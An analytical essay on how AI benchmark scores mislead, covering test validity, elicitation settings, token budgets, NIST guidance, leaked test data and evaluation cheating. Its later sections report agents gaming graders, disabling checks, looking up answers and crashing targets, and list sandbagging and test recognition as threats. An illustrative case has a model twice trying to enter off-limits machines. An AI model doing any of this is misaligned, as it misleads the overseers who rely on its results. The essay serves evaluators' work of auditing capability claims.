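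Other benchmarks have unrepresentative tasks. The AIME, a mathematics exam that researchers often reuse, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers, which are hard for language models. Bean and colleagues use the term "convenience sampling" for choosing whatever tasks are easily available, and 12.3 per cent of the benchmarks relied on it entirely.

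Even well-chosen tasks give misleading results if the answer key is wrong. The Princeton University researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The errors particularly distorted their measurements of whether agents could predict their own success. An agent that confidently gave a correct answer looked overconfident when the key marked it wrong. When the researchers kept only the tasks they had verified, these scores improved for almost every agent.

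A few faulty tasks could reverse the verdict in the invented case. If the scoring script had wrongly failed six of the 166 unsolved tasks, the true count would be 40, or exactly 20 per cent. Alternatively, if 30 of the unsolved tasks were impossible, perhaps because a simulated machine never started, removing them would leave 34 solved out of 170, which is also 20 per cent. The auditor should therefore look for broken tasks among the failures and for accidental passes among the successes.

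A test's validity also depends on the claim its scores are used to support. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, although they think leaked questions have probably raised scores over time. They find it less clear what a high score implies about logical reasoning in general. Similarly, the 200 tasks might be a sound test of intrusion into small simulated networks but a poor test of cyber capability as a whole.

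### Do benchmarks with the same label agree?

Evaluators can check whether a benchmark measures what its label says by comparing its ranking of models with those from other benchmarks. Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank models in a similar order, and each should agree less with a benchmark that measures something else. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. It excluded eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because of problems with answer formats.

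Safety benchmarks of the same kind often disagreed. Two tests of bias, of refusal or of the detection of unsafe content sometimes produced model rankings that were uncorrelated or negatively correlated. Most capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, agreeing even when they were meant to measure different abilities. Benchmarks for "reasoning" agreed with those for "knowledge" about as closely as they agreed with one another.

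Desai and colleagues then looked at individual answers, using item response theory, a statistical method from educational and psychological testing. In its simplest form, the probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − bⱼ)),

where θᵢ is the model's ability and bⱼ is the difficulty of the question. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the formula once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They compared how well the two versions predicted answers they had held back. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that the fitted formula ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Separate abilities for reasoning and knowledge raised it by only 0.011, less than the gain of 0.016 between pairs of reasoning benchmarks.

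The method can detect a real difference between abilities. Treating refusal and over-refusal (the tendency to refuse harmless requests) as separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.062. Models that do well at refusing harmful requests tend to do badly on over-refusal tests, so one ability score cannot describe both.

The way a benchmark is scored also affects which other benchmarks it resembles. In a joint analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, a shared scoring format (coefficient 0.275) predicted agreement more strongly than a shared concept (0.138). Tests in which a language model grades free-form answers formed a separate group. Two intrusion benchmarks could therefore agree partly because they use the same kind of grader.

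Some benchmarks appear to be mislabelled. BBQ, for example, is meant to test social bias. One question describes a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the text does not say. A biased model might choose the man, but so might one that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.23).

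These results do not prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability. Some models are better than others at almost everything, and Desai and colleagues did not control for this general ability. Children's height and vocabulary also rise together with age, although they are different traits. The benchmarks in the study all used single exchanges, so the findings may not carry over to agents that work through a network step by step. The results still give auditors good reason to look at a benchmark's questions before accepting that it measures the ability it is named for.

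### The request for a wider scope

The finding about BBQ bears on a complaint about AI 800-2 from the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil-society organisations, which welcomed the draft but asked NIST to extend it. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) asks that evaluators in fields such as housing, lending and employment include testing for discrimination in their objective under Practice 1.1. They would test whether outputs differ for people who differ only in a protected characteristic such as race, and whether results are unequal between groups. Under Practice 1.2, they would record whether a benchmark can detect such disparities.

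The NFHA applied the draft to language models that recommended houses to buyers. It concluded that the most important decisions came at the start, when evaluators defined what to measure. Automated scoring missed invented answers and faulty prompt templates that staff found by reading the raw data. The organisations therefore want evaluators in these fields to add human review, red teaming and field testing to automated benchmarks, and to monitor systems after release.

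The organisations have a good case that current tests leave a gap. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models, and it may largely measure reasoning. But AI 800-2 concentrates on capability, and whether a model steers buyers towards different areas by race is mainly a question of inclination and impact. NIST could add these two subjects to the draft or cover them in one of the further guidelines it plans. The organisations also ask NIST to "require" several steps, which voluntary guidance cannot do.

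The Princeton University researchers also want a wider scope, with reliability as a separate objective. They point out that many of the draft's practices already apply to properties other than capability, according to its introduction.

### Fixed benchmarks and made-to-measure assessments

NIST's programmes include both fixed tests and assessments designed for a specific use. *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), a NIST draft for a workshop, reports that its planning team did not believe a single meaningful method could measure all of AI. Applications and settings vary too much, and evaluators may want to know about many different properties.

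NIST nevertheless launched a programme of common tests, AITE, in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme gives developers common data, metrics and scoring, but keeps the test data hidden from them. Results are comparable because everyone takes the same test. The programme starts with models that process both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video.

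TEVV-Athlon, the August 2026 draft, takes the other approach. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists its four stages: articulate and organise, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesise and interrogate. According to NIST, the resulting assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

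An electricity company could use the method to decide whether the developer's model should look for weaknesses in the company's own office network:

1. **Articulate and organise.** The company writes down that it wants to find weaknesses without interrupting any service. It decides who will use the results and which systems are off limits.
2. **Define and construct.** It chooses to measure weaknesses found, actions outside the permitted area and the usefulness of the model's reports, which could be its Blocks. The Events could be a trial on a copy of the network with 30 planted weaknesses and a session in which engineers work from the reports. The Tools could be logging software and a questionnaire.
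3. **Apply and measure.** In the trial, the model finds 24 of the 30 weaknesses but twice tries to enter a machine that is off limits. The engineers rate most of its reports as useful.
4. **Synthesise and interrogate.** The company decides to use the model on the copy but not on the live network. It also notes that it planted only weaknesses its staff already knew about, so the trial says little about unfamiliar ones.

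The developer's score of 17 per cent would have told the company almost nothing about the two attempts to leave the permitted area.

NIST tried a layered assessment in the ARIA pilot. Mark Przybocki, a NIST division chief, explains in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that one number is often not enough to describe the performance of complex AI systems. The pilot's three scenarios were giving information about television series without revealing the plot, planning meals, and planning trips. Plot spoilers stood in for information that a system should withhold, such as personal data. NIST tested the applications with fixed prompts, red teamers, and people using them for ordinary purposes. Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations across 508 conversations.

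A measurement tree combined this evidence step by step. At the bottom are answers to individual questions, such as whether the application broke a rule. Higher up are scores for the annotators' labels and the users' perceptions, then for each type of test, and finally for the application as a whole. The report gives one example for each scenario:

| Risk score (maximum 10; higher is worse) | Trip planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
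|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary use | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

In each example, the overall score equals the worst of the three scores above it. An average would have given the meal planner 4.16 instead of 6.30. The meal planner did best in ordinary use and worst on the fixed prompts, which included requests for nut-free and vegetarian versions of a barbecue. Readers need the whole tree to see this difference, because the overall score doesn't show it.

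The pilot's method was unfinished. NIST matched the annotators' questions to the construct only after the testing, and hopes to do this at the design stage next time. It also plans to develop ways to weight the evidence and carry uncertainty up the tree.

The main objection to tailored assessments is that nobody can compare their results. NIST warns against comparing the columns of its example scores because each has a different application and task. A buyer who receives such assessments from three sellers can't rank their products. A government that wants one capability threshold for all developers would have the same problem.

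Marks, a risk consultant, replies that the flexibility is part of the framework's value. In his experience, organisations can become good at proving they completed an assessment even when they assessed the wrong risk. If a common test measures the wrong thing, the sellers' scores will be comparable but won't help the buyer. He suggests asking what the organisation wanted to learn, why it chose its measurements, what limited the results and what it didn't test.

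This reply works for the electricity company, which has one decision to make about one network, but it works less well for a threshold. A rule that requires safeguards from every developer at 20 per cent makes no sense if each developer chooses its own tasks. Regulators would need a shared set of tasks and a shared definition of success, and developers could add tests for particular uses. The proposed standard on AI testing will not supply the shared tasks or definition, because NIST expects its draft to remain a high-level framework that does not prescribe specific methods.

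### Do the 200 tasks represent real intrusions?

The 200 tasks are a sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. What the 17 per cent describes depends on how the developer drew that sample. The four sampling methods in Bean and colleagues' review would lead to different readings:

| Method | How the developer might have chosen the tasks | What 17 per cent would describe |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience | It reused puzzles from public hacking contests | Success on those contest puzzles |
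| Criterion | It took puzzles that met set rules, such as a minimum of three machines | Success on puzzles that meet the rules |
| Targeted | It listed the main kinds of network and wrote tasks for each | Success across the list, in the proportions the developer chose |
| Random | It drew tasks at random from a defined collection, such as reconstructions of reported break-ins | An estimate of success across the whole collection |

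Randomly sampling tasks from a collection gives the strongest basis for a general claim, but only about that collection. A collection of reported break-ins, for example, would omit every intrusion the victim never noticed, and those may be the most skilful.

The mix of tasks also affects the overall score. Suppose the auditor sorts the tasks and finds that the model broke into 30 of 120 small office networks, four of 60 large company networks and none of 20 industrial networks. Its success rates were 25, 7 and 0 per cent. If the developer had included 160 office networks, 30 company networks and 10 industrial ones, the same success rates would have produced 42 solved tasks, or 21 per cent. The model would have crossed the threshold without any change in its ability. The developer should be able to explain why it chose its original mix.

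Real networks may also have features that none of the simulations include. If the developer's simulated networks have no staff watching for alarms, the model can set off alarms without being stopped, and its score may overstate how well it would do in a real attack. If the tasks exclude deceiving employees, the score may be too low, because a real attacker could use the model to write a convincing email that gets an employee to reveal a password, then log in with it. The auditor has no reason to assume that these errors cancel out.

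The auditor could ask experienced penetration testers to compare a sample of the tasks with networks they have entered for clients. If the developer can supply results for enough other models, the auditor could also check whether the 200 tasks rank those models in much the same order as another good test of intrusion does. The ranking should be less similar to the one from a general programming test. If it is just as similar, the auditor should ask whether the 200 tasks mainly measure programming.

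## How test settings change the score

Even if the 200 tasks represented real intrusions perfectly, the developer could have got a different score from the same model. Its staff chose the instructions, tools, computing budget and number of attempts, and each choice could have changed the count of 34. Elicitation is evaluators' term for finding settings that bring out a model's best performance.

A genuine success shows that the model can break into that network under those settings. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the settings may have held it back. The score of 17 per cent is therefore a lower limit on capability. To support its claim that the model is below the threshold, the developer needs an upper limit that also holds for attackers who use better settings than its staff did.

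Let S(s) be the share of tasks the model solves under settings s, and let A be all the settings within an attacker's reach. The claim is then about

max S(s), over all s in A.

The developer measured the score at only one combination of settings. If an attacker could use those settings, the highest score an attacker could reach is at least 17 per cent, unless the run was lucky, but the measurement doesn't show how much higher it could be. If the developer spent more on computing than any attacker could afford, the score might overstate the danger. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that evaluators looking for dangerous capabilities have to test models at the upper limit of their abilities, and that this is far from straightforward.

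### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares a model's performance, including the number of actions it takes, with a human baseline, so it is not simply the percentage of games won. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the same model, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

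The model got the lower score with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which offers every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It got the higher one with the Provider Adapter harness. This uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long conversations, a technique called compaction. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts:

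| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Gain in points | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
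| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. Changing the harness helped least at maximum effort and most at low effort. The higher scores also cost less at every level, so OpenAI's features did not raise them simply by using more computing. More effort usually helps, but in the Standard harness the model did worse at low effort than with no reasoning effort.

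News reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the earlier model had used the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison without mentioning this. With that harness for both models, the scores are 62.7 and 7.8 per cent, which is still a very large lead for Astra but smaller than the reports suggested.

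OpenAI had complained about the harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every move, and lost the oldest part of the record once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI reran the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in this result because it tested its own model and recommends its own software, but ARC Prize later found a gain with Astra too.

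ARC Prize now reports both results, labelled, because they have different uses. A buyer comparing models from several companies can use the Standard score. Anyone making a safety claim has to account for the higher score, because attackers can use the provider's features too.

### From the prompt to further training

An unclear prompt can lower a score. A model told to "assess" a network might write a report on its weaknesses instead of breaking in. Clearer instructions would raise the score without changing the model. Even rewording a request without changing its meaning can affect the result. Researchers at Princeton University found that agents often coped with real technical faults but failed after this kind of rewording.

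Tools usually raise a score. In the flaw-finding example, the model found 35 flaws when it could run programs, up from 20 when it couldn't. But tools can lower a score if the model has trouble with their format. NIST advises evaluators to standardise what agents may use in each benchmark.

The harness also determines what the model remembers and when a run ends. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) studied agents during long attempts to exploit software flaws. The agents repeatedly stopped or wrote that a task was impossible. With a different method of condensing their records, they kept making progress late in the run and finished with better results at lower cost. An evaluator who accepted the first claim that a task was impossible would have underestimated them.

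The effect of more attempts depends on how the evaluator combines them. If a model has probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a task on 5 per cent of attempts (p = 0.05) has a 64 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts (k = 20). If ten of the developer's 166 unsolved tasks were of this kind, twenty attempts at each would add about six solved tasks and bring the count to the threshold of 40. An average over the attempts would stay near 5 per cent on those tasks however often the developer repeated them, and a majority vote would usually count them as failures.

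Refusals lower a score, as they did when the public version of the model refused 60 tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to state whether safeguards were on and why, and to describe any attempts to bypass them.

Further training on tasks like those in the test can raise a score substantially, though it may make the model worse at other things. This matters most for models that anyone can download and train. If developers have several trained versions of a model, METR (2024) advises them to use the version and harness that perform best, or to justify testing only some versions.

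### How much a larger budget adds

Evaluators usually measure an agent's computing budget in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports work with the security company Irregular and concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cyber attacks.

Long tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token budget can cut them off while still allowing a full attempt at short ones. AISI's example is "The Last Ones", a simulated network exercise that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested could complete the exercise with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported no completions.

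The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete reliably, measured in human working time. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, this length doubled every 67 to 91 days when AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per task, and every 40 to 50 days when it allowed 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so a developer that kept the same budget for years would underestimate its later models more than its earlier ones.

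*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tests the effects of larger token budgets, compaction and repeated submissions in a controlled comparison. In some runs, the models decided whether to try again. In others, they received minimal feedback on whether an answer was correct. Repeated submissions helped broadly, but the value of larger budgets and of feedback varied by benchmark. The paper recommends reporting capability as a function of compute and comparing model generations at matched budgets over a wide range.

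Raising the token limit does not always raise a model's score. In a joint testing exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model's failures on the hacking benchmark Cybench came when its tokens ran out, but much higher simulated limits produced almost no further successes. The model may have been using its tokens without making progress. Most of the models' successes needed fewer than 2.5 million tokens. AISI also found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of its longest narrow cyber tasks even with 2.5 million tokens, so a higher limit could hardly raise their scores on that set. Evaluators therefore have to measure the effect of the token limit for each model and set of tasks, and cannot apply one general correction.

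### Four aims that conflict

Under Practice 2.1 of AI 800-2, evaluators design the test protocol for comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation. External validity means test conditions resemble real use, and "performance optimisation" is the draft's term for elicitation.

When models need different settings to do their best, an evaluator can't both test them under identical conditions and see the best each can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that scoring criteria and graders should always be the same for every model. Prompts and settings can differ if the evaluator wants to measure what each model can do, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its ability.

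AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens in its tests. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI keeps this limit so that its results remain comparable, while acknowledging that it holds the models back. AISI also said that without a limit, the newest models would succeed so often that it could not calculate the length of task they can handle. Results under this limit can show a trend, but they cannot support a claim about the most an attacker could achieve.

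Cost makes the choice harder. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens, running the 200 tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens each would cost up to $1,000. Raising the limit to 30 million tokens would increase the maximum cost to $12,000, and allowing five attempts per task would increase it to $60,000. A large developer could easily pay that, but a small audit firm might not be able to. AI 800-2 includes an example agent budget of 500,000 weighted tokens, according to DCOD's *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026). The weighting makes exact comparison difficult, but a budget around that size would probably be too small for the longest cyber tasks.

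External validity depends on whose use the evaluator has in mind. For a dangerous capability, realistic conditions are those a determined attacker would work under, so external validity and optimisation mostly require the same test. They require different tests only when further elicitation would take more money or skill than any plausible attacker has. The developer should therefore describe the attacker before choosing an elicitation budget.

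### Running and debugging the test

AI 800-2 also covers tracking results (Practice 2.3) and debugging (Practice 2.4). The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science follows a similar order, adding a step for writing the evaluation code between designing the evaluation and running it, and refers readers to AI 800-2 for more detail.

The network agreed on these practices in stages. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes a December 2025 meeting in San Diego where members, companies and technical organisations looked for common ground. The network published a preliminary list of agreed practices and open questions in February, and the fuller guide for third-party evaluators in July.

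The guide tells evaluators to begin with small runs and move to the full set only when they are confident everything works. They should keep complete logs with the version of the model, the code and all settings, and label each run as debugging, development or final. Those labels would help an auditor check whether the developer had passed off a poor final run as a debugging run. Evaluators should also read the transcripts of failures to look for technical faults.

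The way a model is hosted can also lower its score. Companies that run models for customers sometimes store them at lower numerical precision to save money, or configure them incorrectly. The network therefore recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences.

Elicitation can also make a score too high. If staff adjust a prompt until it works on the same tasks they report, they may fit it to the peculiarities of those tasks. The network calls failing to use separate data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five tasks for exploration and 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, with 20 to 30 per cent held back until the final test.

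For the developer's 200 tasks, that could mean four for exploration, 146 for tuning and 50 for the final test. The threshold would be ten tasks out of 50, and a score near 17 per cent would mean eight or nine, so one or two tasks would decide the verdict. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. The developer could keep more tasks for the final test, or tune on similar tasks from elsewhere.

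The members did not settle whether versions of an evaluation that use less computing count as good practice, or what an evaluator with little money should do first. Tests of agents are formally outside the guide, although many of its practices apply to them. An auditor of the 200 intrusion tasks would have to turn to AI 800-2 for the design of the harness and the limits on a run. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) praises the draft for covering agents' harnesses, their token, time and cost budgets, and the conditions for stopping open-ended tasks.

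### What a standard should fix

A standard that fixed every setting would soon be out of date. If its authors had prescribed ARC Prize's Standard harness in early 2026, evaluators following it would have missed more than a third of Astra's best score. A standard that fixed nothing would let each developer choose the settings that gave the most convenient result. A reasonable division for tests of dangerous capabilities would be:

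| Setting | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of success, graders | Fix | Different scoring makes results incomparable |
| Safeguards | Fix as off | Refusals hide ability |
| Number of attempts and how to combine them | Fix | An average and a best result can differ greatly |
| Range of token budgets | Fix | Readers can see whether the score is still rising |
| Separate tasks for tuning and final test | Fix | Tuning on the final tasks inflates the score |
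| Prompts, tools and harness | Disclose | The best choice differs between models and changes quickly |
| Model version, provider, reasoning effort | Disclose | Others need them to repeat the test |
| Settings tried and rejected | Disclose | Readers can judge how hard the evaluator tried |

Disclosing how a test was run would by itself improve on current practice. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began their review, *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, because papers that named the same model and benchmark reported different scores, and readers could not tell whether the harness, the settings, the choice of tasks or the grader caused the difference.

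But a developer could disclose that it had made very little effort to elicit the model's capabilities and still report a low score, so the standard would also need to set a minimum level of effort. It could require the evaluator to test the model with both a common harness and the best one available for that model. It could also require the evaluator to keep raising the budget until doubling it produced almost no new successes or the cost exceeded what the assumed attacker could pay.

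A safety margin could allow for improvements made after the test. Suppose outside teams tested the developer's last few models six months after release and, with newer tools, typically solved 50 per cent more tasks than the developer had. A standard could then require the measured score, multiplied by 1.5, to stay below the threshold. With a threshold of 20 per cent, the model could solve at most 26 of the 200 tasks, so the developer's result of 34 would be too high.

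The right multiplier is uncertain. The harness changes multiplied the ARC-AGI-3 score by 1.6 for Astra and by almost three for GPT-5.6 Sol, but those were puzzle games, and the effect on intrusion tasks may be different. Multiplying a high score can also give a result above 100 per cent, which is impossible. A standard would do better to specify how evaluators calculate the margin from earlier gains on the same kind of task than to set one number for everyone.

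Any margin will eventually run out. Tokens may become cheaper, which would let attackers afford larger budgets even if the model stays the same. The Box Commons criticises AI 800-2 for treating evaluation as a single event and not advising when to repeat it. A standard could give each result an expiry date and require an earlier retest if token prices fall sharply or a much better harness is released.

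### A larger budget for the 200 tasks

Suppose the developer in the invented case allowed 2.5 million tokens per task. The auditor can learn something from the existing logs before paying for a new run. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, limited each run by cost and did not tell the agents about their cost or token budgets. Its authors could therefore read off the success rate at any lower limit from the same runs. If the developer also kept its limit from the model, the auditor can sort the 34 successes by the number of tokens they took:

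| Tokens allowed per task | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 14 | 7% |
| 1 million | 22 | 11% |
| 1.5 million | 27 | 13.5% |
| 2 million | 31 | 15.5% |
| 2.5 million | 34 | 17% |

The gains shrink, but the last half-million tokens still added three tasks. If the next four half-million-token steps added two, two, one and one tasks, the model would reach the threshold of 40 at 4.5 million tokens. It might also gain nothing more, like the model on Cybench, so the auditor has to run the test.

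The logs also show how the 166 failures ended. Suppose the model ran out of tokens on 90 tasks, gave up on 60 and met technical faults on 16. A larger token budget could help with the first group, and the second may need a harness that makes the model continue. Someone has to fix the faults in the last 16 tasks before they count as evidence. The auditor would look most closely at the large company networks, where the model broke into only four of 60, because a low token limit affects long tasks most. Six more successes there would reach the threshold.

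Rerunning all 166 failed tasks with 30 million tokens each would cost at most about $10,000 at the invented price. The auditor should also rerun some of them with the old token budget, because some of the new successes may come from the second attempt rather than the extra tokens.

If the model solved nine more tasks, the total would be 43, or 21.5 per cent, and the developer's claim would be false. If it solved only two more, the auditor could report that it had solved 18 per cent of the tasks with the harness tested and up to 30 million tokens per task. That result would support the developer's claim much better than the original run did, but it would leave almost no room for a better harness to raise the score without making the claim false.

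## Leaked answers, cheating and models that recognise a test

If a larger token budget brought the model in the invented case to 43 solved tasks, the auditor would still have to find out how the model solved them. It might have met some of the tasks in training, or satisfied the scoring script without breaking into anything. Other problems could have kept the count too low. Four threats to a score call for different checks:

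| Threat | Effect on the measured capability | How an evaluator can detect it | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination: test questions or answers in the training data | Raises it | Search the training data, look for recited test items, compare with new or altered tasks | Leaked material that the model uses but never recites |
| Evaluation cheating: exploiting a flaw in the test | Raises it, if the evaluator counts the successes | Read transcripts, close the loophole and rerun | Shortcuts that no reviewer thought to look for |
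| Evaluation awareness: recognising the test | Can raise or lower it | Read the model's reasoning, ask it to tell tests from real use, examine its internal activity | Recognition that leaves no trace in the text |
| Deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging" | Lowers it | Train the model briefly on the test tasks and see whether the score jumps | Whether a jump reflects concealed ability or new learning |

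A buyer who sees a high score advertised should worry most about contamination and cheating, which can inflate it. The developer in the invented case claims a low score, so the auditor should worry more about anything that lowers it. An inflated score would at worst make the developer add safeguards it didn't need.

### Contamination

An auditor with the whole training corpus could search it for passages that match the test questions. According to *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026), developers seldom disclose enough about their training data for such a search, even when they publish the model. Auditors then have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour. One sign is that the model assigns unusually high probability to the exact wording of a test question. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, reports that later training on human feedback can erase this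 sign. It also reports that training on masked or altered test questions can raise scores almost as much as training on clean examples of the same kind, so a search for exact copies would miss some contamination.

Evidence is much stronger when a model writes out test questions that nobody showed it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for this in four base models, which have had only the first, broad stage of training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, then let it go on writing after its answer. They counted another question as leaked only if the model reproduced it in full, with its options and reference answer. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, continued through the test in order and even copied a spelling mistake. The researchers then recalculated each model's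 average over 20 benchmarks, giving no credit for leaked questions:

| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | Original average | Average without credit for leaked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, but its adjusted average is not an estimate of its real ability. The method assumes that the model would have failed every leaked question, which lowers ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100 to 3.66 per cent. A model that can program at all would probably have scored higher than that without the leak. The method can also overstate ability, because it misses leaked questions that a model has absorbed but doesn't recite word for word.

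Later stages of training can leak test material too. Terminal-Bench 4.0 checks agents' work with hidden tests. One of its tasks is to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale, and the instructions give no vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list the task's instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden test checks. An automatic judge found apparent hidden rules of this kind in its answers on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with six for the earlier Kimi K3. Kimi K3.1 Pro also solved 83.8 per cent of 89 familiar coding tasks and 68.0 per cent of altered versions. That drop is weaker evidence of leakage, because the alterations might have made the tasks harder.

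*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, concludes that no single method detects every type of contamination, and that a clean result today doesn't guarantee the benchmark will stay clean. It recommends that an audit record what may have leaked, what access the auditor had, how often the detector raises false alarms, and the time between the benchmark's release and the model's training cutoff. If the developer in the invented case wrote its 200 tasks after training ended and never published them, direct contamination is unlikely. If it adapted them from public hacking contests, the auditor should assume that the model was trained on some of the solutions.

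### Hidden questions

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE) hides its test data from developers to prevent contamination. According to NIST's road map (2026), outside organisations can take part as data providers or model providers. Data providers submit an original dataset that others can't obtain, together with a task to perform on it. Model providers submit a model, which NIST runs on the tasks. NIST then publishes each model's scores with measures of uncertainty. It treats the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for sensitive material.

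The programme began with three tests and results from a single model. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tasks, but will accept only a very limited number of new ones in the first phase. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on other data and tasks. None of the opening tests measures an ability such as network intrusion, so the developer in the invented case could not use AITE to support its claim.

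Secrecy also prevents outsiders from inspecting the questions. Researchers found the grading errors in τ-bench and the reasoning problem in BBQ by examining the tasks. With a sequestered test, only NIST and the data provider can do that, and everyone else has to trust that the answer key is right and that the questions measure what they are labelled as measuring. NIST could let outsiders check some of the questions by publishing a sample or by releasing old sets after replacing them. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends a similar compromise for transcripts, with evaluators sharing a representative subset and holding back the rest.

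Evaluators also have to keep hidden questions secret during the test, because a developer could record any that are sent to a model on its own servers. Even if the questions stay secret, an agent could still exploit a flaw in the scoring.

### What CAISI found in its own logs

In December 2025, CAISI published a review of cheating in its own agent evaluations. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". The definition applies whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or understood that a solution was unwelcome. CAISI's *Background* to the review explains that cheating makes the score misleading in either case, and puts models that solve the task as intended at a disadvantage.

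The review divides cheating into two types. In "solution contamination", the agent gets hold of the answer during the test, whereas ordinary contamination happens in training. In "grader gaming", the agent satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task. CAISI found both:

- On Cybench, agents searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs. This produced a successful solution in at least 0.3 per cent of the logs.
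- On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, at least 0.1 per cent of the logs had a success that came from looking up a newer version of the code, and 0.2 per cent had one that came from disabling checks.
- On CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit a particular software vulnerability, agents crashed the target server by cruder means in at least 4.8 per cent of the logs.

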